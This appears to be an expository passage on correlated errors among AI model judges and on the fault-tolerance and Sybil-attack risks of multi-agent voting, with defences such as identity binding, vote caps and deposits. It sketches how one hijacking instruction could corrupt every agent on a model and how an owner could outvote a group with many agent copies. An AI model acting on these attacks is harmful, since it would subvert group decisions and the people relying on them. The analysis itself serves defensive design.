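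Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, this gives about 2.2. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be worth only about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

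Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be ambiguous sentences that the models read differently from most people. Mathematics problems are less open to interpretation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would miss just over 2%. So even a designer who measures how often two models fail together may underestimate how often all of them do. A few faulty answer keys could also contribute, because they would make every model seem wrong.

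Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept one is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

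Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of the claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations, and found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of shared false beliefs was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

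Even models that reason differently can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to corrupted search indexes and shared tools as common causes. The false belief about the scorer also came from a single source, in this case one paper.

### A hundred agents on two models

Suppose a hundred agents must choose between patch A, which works, and patch B, which does not. Sixty of them run on one model and 40 on another. If an attacker finds an instruction that hijacks every agent on one of the models, at least 40 are corrupted, which is more than the 33 that the classical bound allows.

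Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance would then lose its guarantee. Two sets of 67 agents could share only corrupted members, so honest agents could install different patches. The corrupted agents could also stay silent, leaving only 60 to answer when the protocol needs 67.

Using two models can even make it more likely that the group exceeds the bound. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of having such a flaw:

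| How the 100 agents are divided | Chance that more than 33 are corrupted |
|---|---|
| One model | 10% |
| Two models, with 60 and 40 agents | 19% |
| Four models, with 25 agents each | 5% |
| Ten models, with 10 agents each | 1% |
| Every agent fails independently, with a 10% chance | Less than one in ten billion |

With two models, a flaw in either is enough to break the bound, although it no longer corrupts the whole group. If the agents are divided equally among four models, at least two models must fail to break it. But the calculation assumes the models' flaws are independent. If there is also a 5% chance of an attack that works on every model, the risk is at least 5% however the agents are divided.

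A shared mistake has a different effect from a shared vulnerability. Suppose the 40 agents follow the protocol but all misjudge B as the better patch. They count as uncorrupted, so the guarantee of agreement still holds. In a majority vote, however, B wins if 11 of the other 60 also get it wrong. If those 60 are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, B wins more often than not. If the 60 share the mistake instead, B wins even if the other 40 are all correct.

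### One member under many names

Fault bounds also hold only if the group can count its members. In a Sybil attack, one participant joins under many names and casts a vote with each. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

A group might give every member a hard puzzle to check that each name belongs to a different participant. A participant with ten times the usual computing power could solve ten puzzles and keep ten names. If the group tested members at different times, the same computer could answer for one name after another. The test therefore works only if everyone has similar resources and takes it at the same time.

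In the running case, the 90 honest members lose the classical guarantee once they face 45 corrupted ones. The ten liars could exceed that number by registering five names each, because a protocol that counts names, or any rule based on a quorum, would treat them as 50 members.

An AI agent is a running program, so its owner can cheaply start another copy by paying for more computation. Each copy can hold its own conversations and argue in its own style. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. A vote on the site would have counted some people many times, even if many owners had honest reasons for running several agents.

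*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an attacker with many identities that are each valid, so checking credentials one at a time does not expose the attack. Digital signatures have the same limitation, because they show that two messages came from the same key but not that two keys belong to different agents. The attacker's identities can also build good reputations by praising one another.

### What admission checks can do

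The most direct remedy for a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many, is an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only this kind of certification could eliminate the attack completely. Someone must check by hand or in person that nobody registers twice, which is slow and costly, and the authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities. A leaderless group can let the authority control only admission and still make its own decisions, but anyone who corrupts the authority can fill the group with deceptive members.

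Ants solve part of this problem by recognizing nestmates by scent. AI agents have no equivalent trait because a copy behaves like the original, so designers tie agents to their owners instead. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent identity to a verified person or organization. This makes false identities harder to create and gives victims someone to hold responsible. It does not limit how many agents one owner can run, so the group also needs a cap on votes per owner. With a cap of three, an attacker who wanted 45 votes would need 15 verified owners.

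Another approach is to charge for influence, as in the robot swarms with token stakes. If each name needs its own deposit, an attacker using 45 names needs 45 deposits. If votes count in proportion to the deposit, an attacker gains nothing by splitting one deposit among many names. The fault bound then applies to attackers' share of the money instead of their share of the members. A rich enough attacker can still exceed it, so the deposit has to be large compared with what an attacker would gain from a wrong decision.

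A company that runs all hundred agents can keep a list of them, but they may still share errors, since all of them may run on one model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing the members of a quorum by how strongly their errors correlate in tests, instead of just counting them. Those tests must resemble the decisions the group will face. In Chen's experiments, the share of questions that every model got wrong was 5.2% in mathematics, 7.9% in programming and 12.7% on science questions without multiple-choice options.
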